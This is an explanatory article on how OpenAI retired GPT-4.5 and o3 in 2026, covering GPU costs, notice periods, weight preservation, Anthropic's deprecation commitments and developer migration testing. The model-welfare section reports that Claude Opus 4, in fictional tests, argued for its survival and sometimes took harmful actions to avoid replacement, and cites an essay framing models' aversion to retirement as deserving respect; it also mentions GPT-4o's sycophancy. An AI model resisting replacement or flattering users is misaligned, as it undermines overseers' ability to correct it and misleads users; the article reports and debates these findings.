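Alibaba tried Aegaeon on 47 models in its marketplace and cut the number of GPUs they needed from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%. Average GPU utilization rose from between 13.3% and 33.9% to 48.1%. The researchers saw no disruption to the service in the 70 hours they report. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has confirmed that it uses the core technology in Model Studio.

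### Would this have worked for GPT-4.5?

The marketplace figures are good evidence that rarely used models waste GPUs, since they come from a real service with customers. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI could have avoided the waste, because the results of Alibaba's trial may not carry over to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The largest models in the trial had 72 billion parameters and ran on four GPUs each, and GPT-4.5 would be 55 to 70 times larger if the outside guesses are right.

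A model's size alone might not make switching to it much slower, because each GPU loads only its own share of the weights and all of them can load in parallel. But OpenAI would have to switch perhaps a hundred GPUs at once and interrupt every conversation on them. It would also need enough ordinary memory nearby to hold several terabytes of weights.

A bigger obstacle was that ChatGPT had too few legacy models to share GPUs the way Alibaba did. Alibaba saved GPUs by running dozens of models together that were idle at different times. ChatGPT had only a handful, and running them on the same GPUs as a busy model would have slowed the busy model down.

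Speed matters as well. When Xiang and colleagues cut their target times to a fifth of the original, Aegaeon no longer did better than a system that kept two models on each GPU. People who pay $200 a month for a conversational model may not accept a 10-second wait before each reply. The technology is still improving, and *Prism*, by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, describes another way for models to share GPU memory. For now, pooling seems to suit a cloud company with hundreds of small models better than it suits OpenAI with one enormous model.

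### Costs besides GPUs

In the invented example, the nearly idle model costs $600 an hour, or about $5.3 million a year. This is a lot of money for a few hundred answers an hour, but not for a company with tens of millions of paying subscribers. If OpenAI's real costs were similar, GPU rental alone would hardly have forced it to retire GPT-4.5. A shortage of GPUs or the work of maintaining an old model would be a stronger reason.

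Some of the work of keeping a model available concerns safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first Instant version that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it added safeguards. When OpenAI changes its safety rules or finds a new kind of misuse, it has to consider every model that users can still choose. In October 2025, for example, it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress from non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant. GPT-4.5 was a non-reasoning model, so OpenAI presumably had to maintain this routing while users could choose it.

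An update can also cause problems in just one model. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it because the company's monitoring tools had flagged more of the model's content. OpenAI has to watch for such problems in every model it offers, even those few people use.

New features add to the work of keeping old models. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced memory sources, which show users what past information shaped an answer, across all ChatGPT models, so engineers had to make the feature work with the old ones too. Leaving old models without new features confuses users. Even when o3-pro was new, it couldn't generate images or use canvas.

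The hardware also changes. OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for two recent Nvidia systems, the GB200 and GB300, and trained and ran it on them. OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to analyze weeks of traffic and find a better way to divide work among the GPUs, which made the model generate text over 20% faster. Repeating that effort for GPT-4.5 would have benefited very few people. OpenAI hasn't cited any of these factors as a reason for the retirements, so their importance is an inference.

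### Higher prices, slower service or open weights

Some GPT-4.5 users had asked OpenAI in 2025 to charge more for the model instead of withdrawing it. In the invented example, the nearly idle model costs $438,000 a month. About 4,400 people could cover that by each paying an extra $100 a month, and each would get around 83 answers a month. Some enthusiasts might well pay that.

But if GPUs are scarce, the old model has to earn as much as the busy model would on the same GPUs, not just cover its cost. The same 200 GPUs could produce 40,000 answers an hour from the busy model. If each brought in 2 cents, they would earn $800 an hour, so the old model's 500 answers would have to bring in $1.60 each. This comparison only applies if the company has customers waiting for the extra answers.

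OpenAI charges extra for better service, but mostly on new models. Developers could pay 2.5 times the normal price for priority processing with GPT-5.5. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company introduced a $500-a-month plan that let subscribers use its GPT-6 Astra model at a higher speed. OpenAI evidently believes that some customers will pay a lot, and has chosen to sell them speed rather than access to old models.

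Answering requests in one daily batch would save far more. One copy of the nearly idle model could answer a day's 12,000 requests in 36 minutes for $180, or 1.5 cents per answer, plus the cost of the time needed to load the weights. OpenAI already offers developers a half-price service for GPT-5.5 requests that can wait. A researcher rerunning an experiment on o3 could wait until the next day, but most of GPT-4.5's admirers wanted it for conversation, for which such a delay would make it useless. A company could keep conversation possible by running an old model for an hour or two each day, but OpenAI has shown no sign of considering this.

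The most radical proposal is that OpenAI publish GPT-4.5's weights so others can run it. OpenAI doesn't object to publishing weights in principle, since it released those of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.7, slightly higher than GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5's general ability isn't a strong reason to withhold its weights. A better reason is its skill at persuasion, which stood out in OpenAI's safety tests, because people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI also couldn't take the weights back if a problem emerged later, and competitors could study how it built its largest model.

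If one copy of GPT-4.5 needs 50 or more GPUs, no ordinary user could run it at home even if OpenAI published the model. A hosting company could run it, but like OpenAI it would have idle GPUs, with perhaps fewer customers to share the cost. Universities would probably benefit most, because they could load the model for one experiment and then shut it down.

### Why o3 got 90 days and GPT-4.5 got 30

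OpenAI has not explained the difference, and the other retirements of 2026 show no fixed rule:

| Model | Announcement of removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 January | 15 days |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 18 March | 30 days |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 5 May | Three months |
| GPT-4.5 | 28 May | 30 days |
| o3 | 28 May | 90 days |

The most plausible explanation is cost. OpenAI's last API price for GPT-4.5 was about 38 times its spring 2026 price for o3 on input tokens, and 19 times on output tokens. Prices don't measure costs exactly, but a gap that large suggests that GPT-4.5 was much more expensive to run. OpenAI would also have gained less from removing o3 quickly, because o3 was staying in the API. In the invented example, keeping the nearly idle model running for 60 more days would cost $864,000.

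GPT-4.5's release as a research preview may also have mattered. OpenAI's rules for developers allow much shorter notice for previews than for ordinary models. Those rules don't apply to ChatGPT, but the same thinking may have influenced the decision.

More people may also have used o3, or more of them may have used it for work. Companies need time to test a replacement, and OpenAI had given business customers an extra seven weeks with GPT-4o in their custom GPTs. Outsiders can't check either explanation without usage figures for the two models.

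Users' attachment to the models is unlikely to explain the difference in notice periods. People who chose GPT-4.5 for its conversation were more likely to miss it personally than people who used o3 for mathematics or code, and a warning seems to help strongly attached people most. If OpenAI had set the notice periods by how hard the loss would be, it would probably have given GPT-4.5's users the 90 days.

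## The removal of GPT-4.5 in June 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on Friday, 26 June 2026, a day earlier than it had announced in May. News outlets had repeated the announced date of 27 June, but OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for 26 June list the model as no longer available as of that day. OpenAI gives the same date on its help page for Enterprise and Edu customers. It hasn't maintained that page carefully (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were still listed as available more than four months after their removal), but the two pages agree, and both describe the removal after the fact. OpenAI did not explain the change. 27 June was a Saturday, so its staff may have preferred to make the switch on a working day.

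OpenAI reported the removal at the bottom of that day's notes, below the announcements of a new dictation model and an expansion of its personal finance feature. It removed GPT-4.5 from custom GPTs at the same time, so business customers did not get the extra weeks to adapt that they had with GPT-4o.

Users kept their old conversations and could continue them with GPT-5.5, though OpenAI did not say whether this would be the Instant or Thinking version. GPT-5.5 receives the earlier exchange as text, including GPT-4.5's replies, and writes the next reply. It may pick up some of GPT-4.5's tone, because a model's output depends on the text that comes before it, but the resemblance is likely to fade as the conversation goes on.

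### The end of public access

Unlike GPT-4o and o3, GPT-4.5 had no API version left when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, so the removal ended public access altogether.

Until 26 June, researchers with a subscription could still test GPT-4.5 by typing prompts into ChatGPT. This was enough for a small study, but it was a poor substitute for the API because ChatGPT adds its own instructions to a conversation and nobody can run thousands of trials by hand. Since that date, outsiders have been able to study only the text GPT-4.5 had already produced. For example, GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt passed as human 73% of the time in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests, but nobody outside OpenAI can now test it in a longer one.

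### Reactions

The press reaction was modest and came mostly with the announcement in May. Graham Barlow, TechRadar's AI editor, called the GPT-4 family "the models that changed everything", in a piece quoted by Android Authority. He expected that some people would take the loss badly even if newer models did better on paper. In *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant and Retires GPT-4.5*, Löw reported that developers generally saw o3's retirement as manageable, while many users were disappointed to lose GPT-4.5 because its conversation felt more personal. (She also described GPT-4.5 as technically close to GPT-4o, which is doubtful, since OpenAI presented it as a new and much larger model.)

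Neither article describes a campaign like #Keep4o. GPT-4.5 always had far fewer users than GPT-4o because OpenAI offered it only on paid plans, and at times only on the most expensive one. It was also slow, which made it less attractive for everyday questions. Its admirers had known since the spring of 2025 that OpenAI considered it too expensive to keep in the API.

Those admirers had made their main complaint long before June. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in August 2025, one user wrote in the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* that GPT-5 was indisputably no substitute for GPT-4.5, particularly for producing text.

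### Do the newer models write worse?

At a meeting with developers in January 2026, Sam Altman agreed with users' complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy. He said OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing by giving priority to coding and reasoning, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He expected later GPT-5 models to write better than GPT-4.5. His admission is stronger evidence than forum posts, because he had a commercial reason to deny the problem. His comparison with GPT-4.5 also suggests that OpenAI still treated it as the standard for good prose nearly a year after its release. However, his admission doesn't show that GPT-5.5, the model that took over in June, had the same problem.

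Blind comparisons would be a better test, since people who know which model they are reading may find what they expect. On Arena's website (Arena, 2026), visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site's creative-writing ranking for 22 November 2026 drew on about 1.5 million votes and covered 425 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with a rating of 1,525, four points ahead of the second model.

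On the usual scale for such ratings, the difference between two models corresponds to a predicted share of votes:

`chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))`

Claude Fable 5.2 was barely ahead of the runner-up. Its four-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes, compared with about 64% for a 100-point lead.

Ratings like these can compare GPT-4.5 with its successors only indirectly. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025 and released GPT-5 on 7 August. A website that gets its answers through the API would have had almost no opportunity to show visitors those two models side by side, and none to show GPT-4.5 beside GPT-5.5. The formula has to connect GPT-4.5 to later models through other models that were compared with each of them at different times.

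Suppose that visitors in 2025 preferred a third model to GPT-4.5 in 55% of votes, and that visitors in 2026 preferred GPT-5.5 to the third model in 55% of votes. The formula then predicts that GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-4.5 about 60% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. That is a reasonable guess if voters want the same thing in both years. It could easily be wrong if the third model won in 2025 for its longer answers and GPT-5.5 won in 2026 for its clearer ones, because neither result would show whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-4.5 writes better sentences.

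Votes on single answers also leave out much of what GPT-4.5's admirers valued. Someone who writes a novel with a model over several months cares whether it keeps a character's voice consistent and responds well to criticism, which a voter can't judge by comparing two short stories.

In late April 2026, voters on the site ranked GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort, seventh for text overall, and Claude models held the top places in most categories. People who cared most about prose therefore had reasons to consider other models, but they would not necessarily have preferred GPT-4.5.

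Until 26 June, a researcher could have given GPT-4.5 and a newer model the same few hundred writing prompts in ChatGPT and shown readers the unlabeled pairs of answers. Detecting a 55–45 preference reliably would have required around 800 independent comparisons, which would have been laborious but feasible. The best anyone outside OpenAI can do now is compare GPT-4.5's saved answers with a newer model's answers to the same prompts. People tend to save answers they like, so this would compare GPT-4.5's best work with the newer model's average work.

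Overall, it's likely that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5 in ways that many users noticed, and unclear whether GPT-5.5 did.

Some of the decline users experienced was also a change in OpenAI's rules. *ChatGPT突发封杀令！全球AI写手一夜断粮* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that by late July 2026 ChatGPT was refusing to imitate named authors. Ars Technica tried Stephen King, J.K. Rowling, Amy Tan, Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway, Engadget tried Agatha Christie, and ChatGPT refused all six. It would still follow a description of a style, such as the amount of suspense or the density of dialogue. One Reddit user who had spent months writing a book with ChatGPT returned from a break to find that their usual prompt no longer worked. A writer who switched from GPT-4.5 in June and met these refusals in July might well have blamed the new model's abilities.

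### Why training might favor code over prose

The same article gives a popular explanation for why models might improve at almost everything except writing. It begins with Adam Hunt, a postdoctoral researcher in evolutionary psychiatry at Cambridge. Hunt had long been optimistic about AI, but wrote on 28 July that he was increasingly pessimistic because progress in code and mathematics had not brought similar progress in expression and simple reasoning.

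According to this argument, early language models improved at everything at once because their pretraining text ranged from poems to scientific papers. When those gains slowed, companies turned to reinforcement learning on code, which programs can grade and which GitHub has in huge supply, along with reviews. No comparable program can judge whether a paragraph is well written, so this training doesn't reward better prose, and the model's style depends on what it learned in pretraining. Its prose may even get worse, because training on code changes weights that the model also uses for prose.

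Benchmarks make the problem harder to see. A company that trains a model to do well on tests and then cites similar tests as proof of progress will report steady gains, whether or not the model's writing has improved. 凤凰网 connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

GPT-4.5 fits this account well. OpenAI made it mainly by scaling up pretraining, and it was the last such model that ChatGPT users could choose. Later models were better at code and mathematics, and Altman blamed OpenAI's focus on those skills for GPT-5.2's poor prose.

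However, Altman described the problem as a trade-off in how OpenAI had used its resources, not a permanent direction. If he is right, a company can fix it by putting more effort into writing. Altman is not neutral, but there are independent reasons to think the strong version of the argument is wrong.

Style can be rewarded, but less reliably than code. A company can ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning, much as a test suite scores a program. The popularity and sycophancy of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on such choices, show that the method works and how it can fail. A reward for prose is more expensive to collect than a reward for code and easier to exploit.

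The same model can also do well at both programming and creative writing. Anthropic trains its Claude models heavily for programming, and one of them leads the creative-writing ranking. Reinforcement learning on code evidently doesn't prevent a model from writing prose that people like, though Claude might write even better without it.

GPT-4.5's size is an alternative explanation for its appeal. OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as it later charged for GPT-5.5's, which suggests that the newer model is much smaller, or at least much cheaper to run. If GPT-4.5 handled nuance well because of its size, users lost that ability mainly because large models are expensive, and changing the balance of reinforcement learning wouldn't restore it. GPT-4.5 differed from its successors in both size and training, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

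### What happens to the weights

Public access to GPT-4.5 has ended, but the model probably still exists. Running it takes dozens of expensive GPUs, so cost is a good reason to stop serving it. By an outside estimate, it has 4 to 5 trillion parameters, which means its weights would take up between 4 and 10 terabytes. They would fit on one large hard drive costing a few hundred dollars, so OpenAI would have almost no financial reason to delete them.

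OpenAI has not promised to keep GPT-4.5. When Altman said farewell to GPT-4 in 2025, he promised to keep its weights on a special hard drive for historians, TechRadar reported, but he doesn't appear to have said anything similar about GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not mention GPT-4.5's weights when it announced the retirement or when it carried it out. Altman's remark about GPT-4 was a social media post, not a policy, and it did not specify who could use the drive or when.

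In the OpenAI forum thread *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user asked the company for a clear policy on what happens to weights after retirement, a minimum standard of documentation (including a model's known limitations and its results on behavioral tests), and a formal review before each major removal. The user argued that millions of people first got used to talking to AI through a few particular models, and that later scholars will want to examine those models as well as what people wrote about them.

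### Anthropic's commitments

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic made a much more definite promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and use, ask about any preferences it has for future models, and store the answers with the weights. It did not commit to acting on those preferences.

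The company gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers lose the ability to study old models. Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company said it still had to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* notes the tone of regret in this passage. OpenAI's notices about GPT-4.5 do not express regret.

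In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's commitments excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He added that it would be harder to find practical ways to preserve some access to old models. That seems right, since subscribers and outside researchers can't use a stored model until someone runs it.

Anthropic has since gone furthest with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company kept the model available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers who apply. In its interview, Opus 3 said it was interested in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and planned to publish a weekly essay by the model for at least three months. Staff would review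 the essays but not edit them.

In an earlier trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement. The trial produced more modest requests, for Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page.

Opus 3 is an exception, and Anthropic said it was not committing to do the same for every model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists seven more Claude models that it retired from the API by the end of November 2026:

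| Model | Announced | Retired | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days |
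| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and since December 2025 it has given little more than that. OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice for GPT-4.5, although it was only a preview model. Anthropic has made the stronger promise about preserving models, but it doesn't give people more time to move off them. It hopes to make past models public again "at some point" but hasn't given a date.

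### Should companies release old weights?

Some users would rather not depend on a company's plans. In a press release about the February retirements, #keep4o campaigners demanded that OpenAI restore the retired models to ChatGPT, apologize publicly, and release text-only weights. Text-only weights would presumably leave out a model's sound and image abilities, so OpenAI would give away less of its technology.

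The best argument for release is that it can't be undone, because no single organization can withdraw a model once many universities and archives have copies. Anthropic's promise can last only as long as the company does, and access that a company grants on request can end when its finances or managers change. With a released model, researchers could repeat old experiments exactly and also study the model's internals, which neither ChatGPT nor the API allows.

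The same permanence is the main argument against releasing the weights, particularly for a model as persuasive as GPT-4.5. When OpenAI publishes weights, it prefers to build a model specifically for that. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described how the company released gpt-oss while keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret. OpenAI never meant to publish GPT-4.5's weights, so it would have to test the model again with its safeguards removed.

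In early 2025 Altman wrote, in a comment recorded by Willison, that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't their highest priority. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed an open letter on open weights in July 2026, which would put OpenAI among the signers. Anthropic, which has made the firmest promise to keep its old models, therefore also seems the most reluctant to let others hold them.

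Offering access to GPT-4.5 on request would probably satisfy more people than releasing the model, and at less risk. OpenAI could run it for a few days each quarter for approved researchers. This wouldn't help people who miss it as a conversation partner. OpenAI could also later decide to end the access, so the advantage of a release depends largely on how much one trusts the company.

### Model welfare and its critics

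Anthropic's interviews rest partly on the idea that retirement might matter to the model. The company says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status and treats the interviews as a precaution. Part of its case applies even if they have none. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the researchers left it no acceptable way to preserve itself. A model that expects to be stored rather than deleted may have less reason to resist retirement.

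Starlight (2026) goes further in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them anyway is disrespectful to them. Starlight wrote the essay on behalf of the research group Anima Labs but describes it as unfinished, and the group's founders had not reviewed it. Newer models show much less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. Starlight considers this a safety problem too, because companies need models that can trust them.

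Skeptics see the exercise as a category mistake. The Decoder headlined its article on Opus 3's blog *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about death and farewells, so one would expect them to write movingly about their own ending even if they had no feelings or preferences about it. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that the context of an interview and a model's trust in the company can bias the model's answers.

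The decline in aversion fits either view. Starlight reads it as a sign of damage, while a skeptic would say that the models' statements changed because Anthropic changed the training. Further interviews are unlikely to settle the matter, because the same training shapes what the models say in them.

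## The removal of o3 from ChatGPT and the API, August to December 2026

OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for 26 August 2026 and its API shutdown for 11 December, 107 days later. Between those dates, subscribers who still needed o3 could pay for it by the token through the API. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in the opposite order, removing it from the API first and keeping it in ChatGPT for almost another year.

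### The removal from ChatGPT

o3 very probably left ChatGPT on 26 August, but OpenAI did not mark the day. OpenAI published ChatGPT release notes on 25, 27 and 28 August and none on the 26th. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* have the same gap. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's log of model changes, has no entries between 18 August and 14 October. In June, by contrast, OpenAI had recorded GPT-4.5's removal on the day it happened.

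Park (2026), in *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today*, reported on 26 August that the "o3 model family" was gone. This is weak evidence, because an AI apparently wrote the article (the site, Forkast, calls its writers "minds") and may have repeated the date from the May notice. OpenAI's help page for Enterprise and Edu customers is consistent with the removal but doesn't give its date. The page still listed o3 as a legacy model around 1 July. By 20 November, OpenAI had rewritten it to name no legacy models and to tell administrators to check their own settings.

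The May notice mentioned only o3, so it is less clear what happened to o3-pro. The July help page listed o3-pro separately, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a removal date for it. OpenAI presumably removed it with o3, since the company described o3-pro as the same underlying model with more time to think.

OpenAI also didn't say which model would continue old o3 conversations. It had begun giving paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, on 9 July, so many of those conversations probably continued with that model. A subscriber who tested GPT-5.5 as a replacement for o3 in June may therefore have tested a different model from the one that took over their conversations.

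On 11 September, 16 days after o3's removal date, OpenAI announced that it would retire custom GPTs and offer a way to convert them into plugins. People who had built custom GPTs around o3 therefore had a second migration to plan. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) gives 11 December, the day of o3's API shutdown, as the date OpenAI deprecates custom GPTs.

### Notice in the API

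OpenAI's notice to developers on 11 June covered o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and three GPT-5 variants. The shutdown date was still 11 December when Digital Matters last checked it on 20 November.

The notice confused some readers. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted it as giving 10 December for the GPT-5 models. Time zones might explain the different date, but 10 December is the safer deadline. The developer also asked whether OpenAI was withdrawing only the snapshot `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` or also the general name `gpt-5-mini`. In early August, OpenAI listed only the dated snapshots for this group of models. By 18 November it listed both kinds of name, including `o3` and `o3-2025-04-16`, so switching from one to the other won't keep a program working.

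OpenAI's notice policy also has a level between the six months it promises for generally available models and the two weeks it may give for previews. Specialized variants, such as o3-deep-research, get at least three months. These are some of the notices OpenAI has given, compared with the policy as it stood in November 2026:

| Model | Announced | Shutdown | Notice | Current minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
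| o1-preview | 28 April 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 91 days | As little as two weeks |
| o3-deep-research | 22 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 92 days | Three months |
| o3 and o3-pro | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | Six months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | Six months |
| gpt-image-2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 days | Three months |

o3's developers got exactly the six months that OpenAI promises. GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's got about half, although both look like generally available models and OpenAI doesn't cite safety or legal compliance, the exceptions its policy allows. The shutdown will end the API access that some people used to rebuild their GPT-4o companions after February. It will also force another move on developers who switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1 in 2025, as OpenAI had recommended.

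OpenAI can also change the policy. In August, the three-month notice period covered only specialized variants. By November, OpenAI had added image generation models, and on 10 November it gave users of gpt-image-2 three months' notice. Users of its older image models had received about six months' notice in June.

Developers who can't switch models in time may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, where OpenAI reserves computers for one customer and keeps running the old model on them. OpenAI says this is possible "in some cases" and refers developers to its sales team. The offer is probably most useful to large companies.

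### A recommended replacement that kept changing

OpenAI names a recommended replacement for each model it deprecates. For o3 it named three in about five months:

| Date of the recommendation | For o3 | For o3-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026, recorded by Private DevOps (2026) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| By 3 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol in pro mode |
| By 18 November | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol in pro mode |

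OpenAI added GPT-6.2 Sol to the API on 17 November, so even the third recommendation was no longer the company's newest Sol model. Private DevOps, a consultancy, had advised developers to check the recommendation again on the day they switched.

OpenAI had not deprecated GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the API by 18 November, so programs that used them still worked, including those that developers had moved from o3 to GPT-5.5 in June. The main disadvantage of moving early is that the next move probably comes sooner. o3 will have lasted about 20 months from release to API shutdown. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each last that long, developers who waited for GPT-6.1 Sol will have about five months longer before their next move, because OpenAI released it about five months after GPT-5.5.

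More importantly, a developer who moves early can send the new model a small share of real requests, compare the results, and switch back to o3 if something goes wrong. After 11 December, that is no longer possible in OpenAI's API. I expect most businesses to care more about being able to switch back than about the extra five months, although the developer of a small program with few users might reasonably wait.

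Some developers have already had to switch models because of an earlier shutdown. When OpenAI shut down o1-preview in July 2025, it recommended o3 as the replacement. When it shut down o1-mini on 27 October 2025, it recommended o4-mini, which it later scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Developers who waited until o1-mini's shutdown to move to o4-mini therefore had less than a year before they would need to switch again.

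### What a careful migration tests

Developers first need to find every program that uses the old model. Digital Matters recommends searching code, plugin settings and environment variables (settings stored outside the code) for the model's name, and warns that scheduled jobs nobody watches are the most likely to fail unnoticed. For example, a report that o3 writes on the first of each month wouldn't fail until January. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare outputs, delay and cost before switching.

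To compare outputs, a developer needs a sample of real requests, including rare and difficult ones, with o3's answers saved before the shutdown. Suppose o3 handles 340 of 400 requests correctly and the new model handles 358. The new model is better on average, by 4.5 percentage points. But it may have fixed 30 of o3's failures and broken 12 requests that o3 had handled. A simple check of whether such a difference is more than luck uses only the requests on which the models disagree:

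`z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken)`

Here z is 18 / √42, or about 2.8. Values above 2 are unlikely to arise by chance, so the improvement is probably real. The developer should still read the 12 new failures, because 12 wrong refunds could matter more than 30 better summaries.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testing each request once is not enough. When OpenAI launched o3-pro, it used a stricter test that counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 95% chance of success on each one would pass this test on 81% of questions, while a model with a 90% chance would pass on only 66%. For software that runs the same kind of task thousands of times, this reliability can matter more than a higher average score.

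Cost depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as on the price of each token. Take the summary of a 100,000-token document again, with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | One summary | 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $2 | $8 | 25 cents | $2,480 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | 68 cents | $6,800 |
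| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | 13 cents | $1,300 |

The costs in the table are calculated with the same number of tokens for all three models, but their actual use will differ. GPT-5.5 would have to use 73% fewer output tokens to match o3's output cost. GPT-6.1 Terra is a smaller model that OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-5 mini, not for o3, but if it passes the developer's tests, it would cut the bill roughly in half. For the developer in *Clarification needed*, by contrast, the replacement suggested for GPT-5 mini at the time cost more than the original, and the product made a very large number of calls.

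Models can also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. According to Digital Matters, Anthropic charges a third less per token for Claude Sonnet 5.5 than for Sonnet 4.5 but warns that its newer models produce about 30% more tokens from the same text. At that rate, the same text costs about 13% less. Measuring the bill for a few hundred real requests shows the actual cost.

The delay before a complete answer is roughly

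`delay = waiting time + tokens written / tokens per second`

so a model that writes less isn't necessarily faster. With invented numbers, 6,000 tokens at 100 a second take a minute, while 4,000 tokens at 50 a second take 80 seconds. Developers should look at the slowest few percent of requests as well as the average, because a reasoning model may think for much longer about some questions, and a program that stops waiting after two minutes will fail on exactly those.

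o3-pro needs more than a new model name. Its replacement is GPT-6.1 Sol with a setting, `reasoning.mode: pro`, in one particular part of the API.

OpenAI made testing harder by withdrawing its Evals platform, where developers could store test questions and score models on them. Evals was due to become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November, 11 days before o3. OpenAI recommended another tool, Promptfoo. Developers who had kept their o3 tests in Evals had to move those tests as well as switch their products to another model.

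### Why researchers can't rerun a result after the shutdown

Researchers who want to check a published result from o3 need o3 itself, whereas a business can switch to any model that does the job well enough, and a newer one may do it better. OpenAI has never published o3's weights, so outsiders can use the model only while some company serves it. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service and sets its own retirement dates there, so o3 may last longer on Azure than in OpenAI's API. Once both companies have withdrawn it, outsiders will be unable to rerun a paper's experiments on o3, even if they have the exact prompts and code.

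Suppose a paper reports that o3 broke a promise in 60 of 200 trials, or 30%. If someone repeats the experiment on the same snapshot, chance alone will usually keep the two results within

`1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)`

of each other, where p is the rate and n is the number of trials in each experiment. Here that is about 9 percentage points. A second result of 27% would support the paper, and one of 10% would suggest that the first team had made a mistake or left out an important detail.

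If the second team gets 10% from GPT-6.1 Sol instead, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong, OpenAI trained the newer model to keep promises, or the newer model recognized a published test. The experiment is still worth doing because it measures the newer model, but it can't confirm or refute the claim about o3.

The problem already affects several of the studies of ChatGPT models described earlier. OpenAI's shutdown schedule gives these last dates for the OpenAI models they used:

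| Study | OpenAI models used | Last API date |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, on the Turing test | GPT-4.5 | 14 July 2025 |
| | GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| Schoen and colleagues, on covert actions | o4-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| | o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| Keeman and Keeman, on empathy | o4-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 11 December 2026 |
| | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
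| Wu, on the GPT-4o protests | GPT-4o mini, to classify posts | 14 January 2027 |

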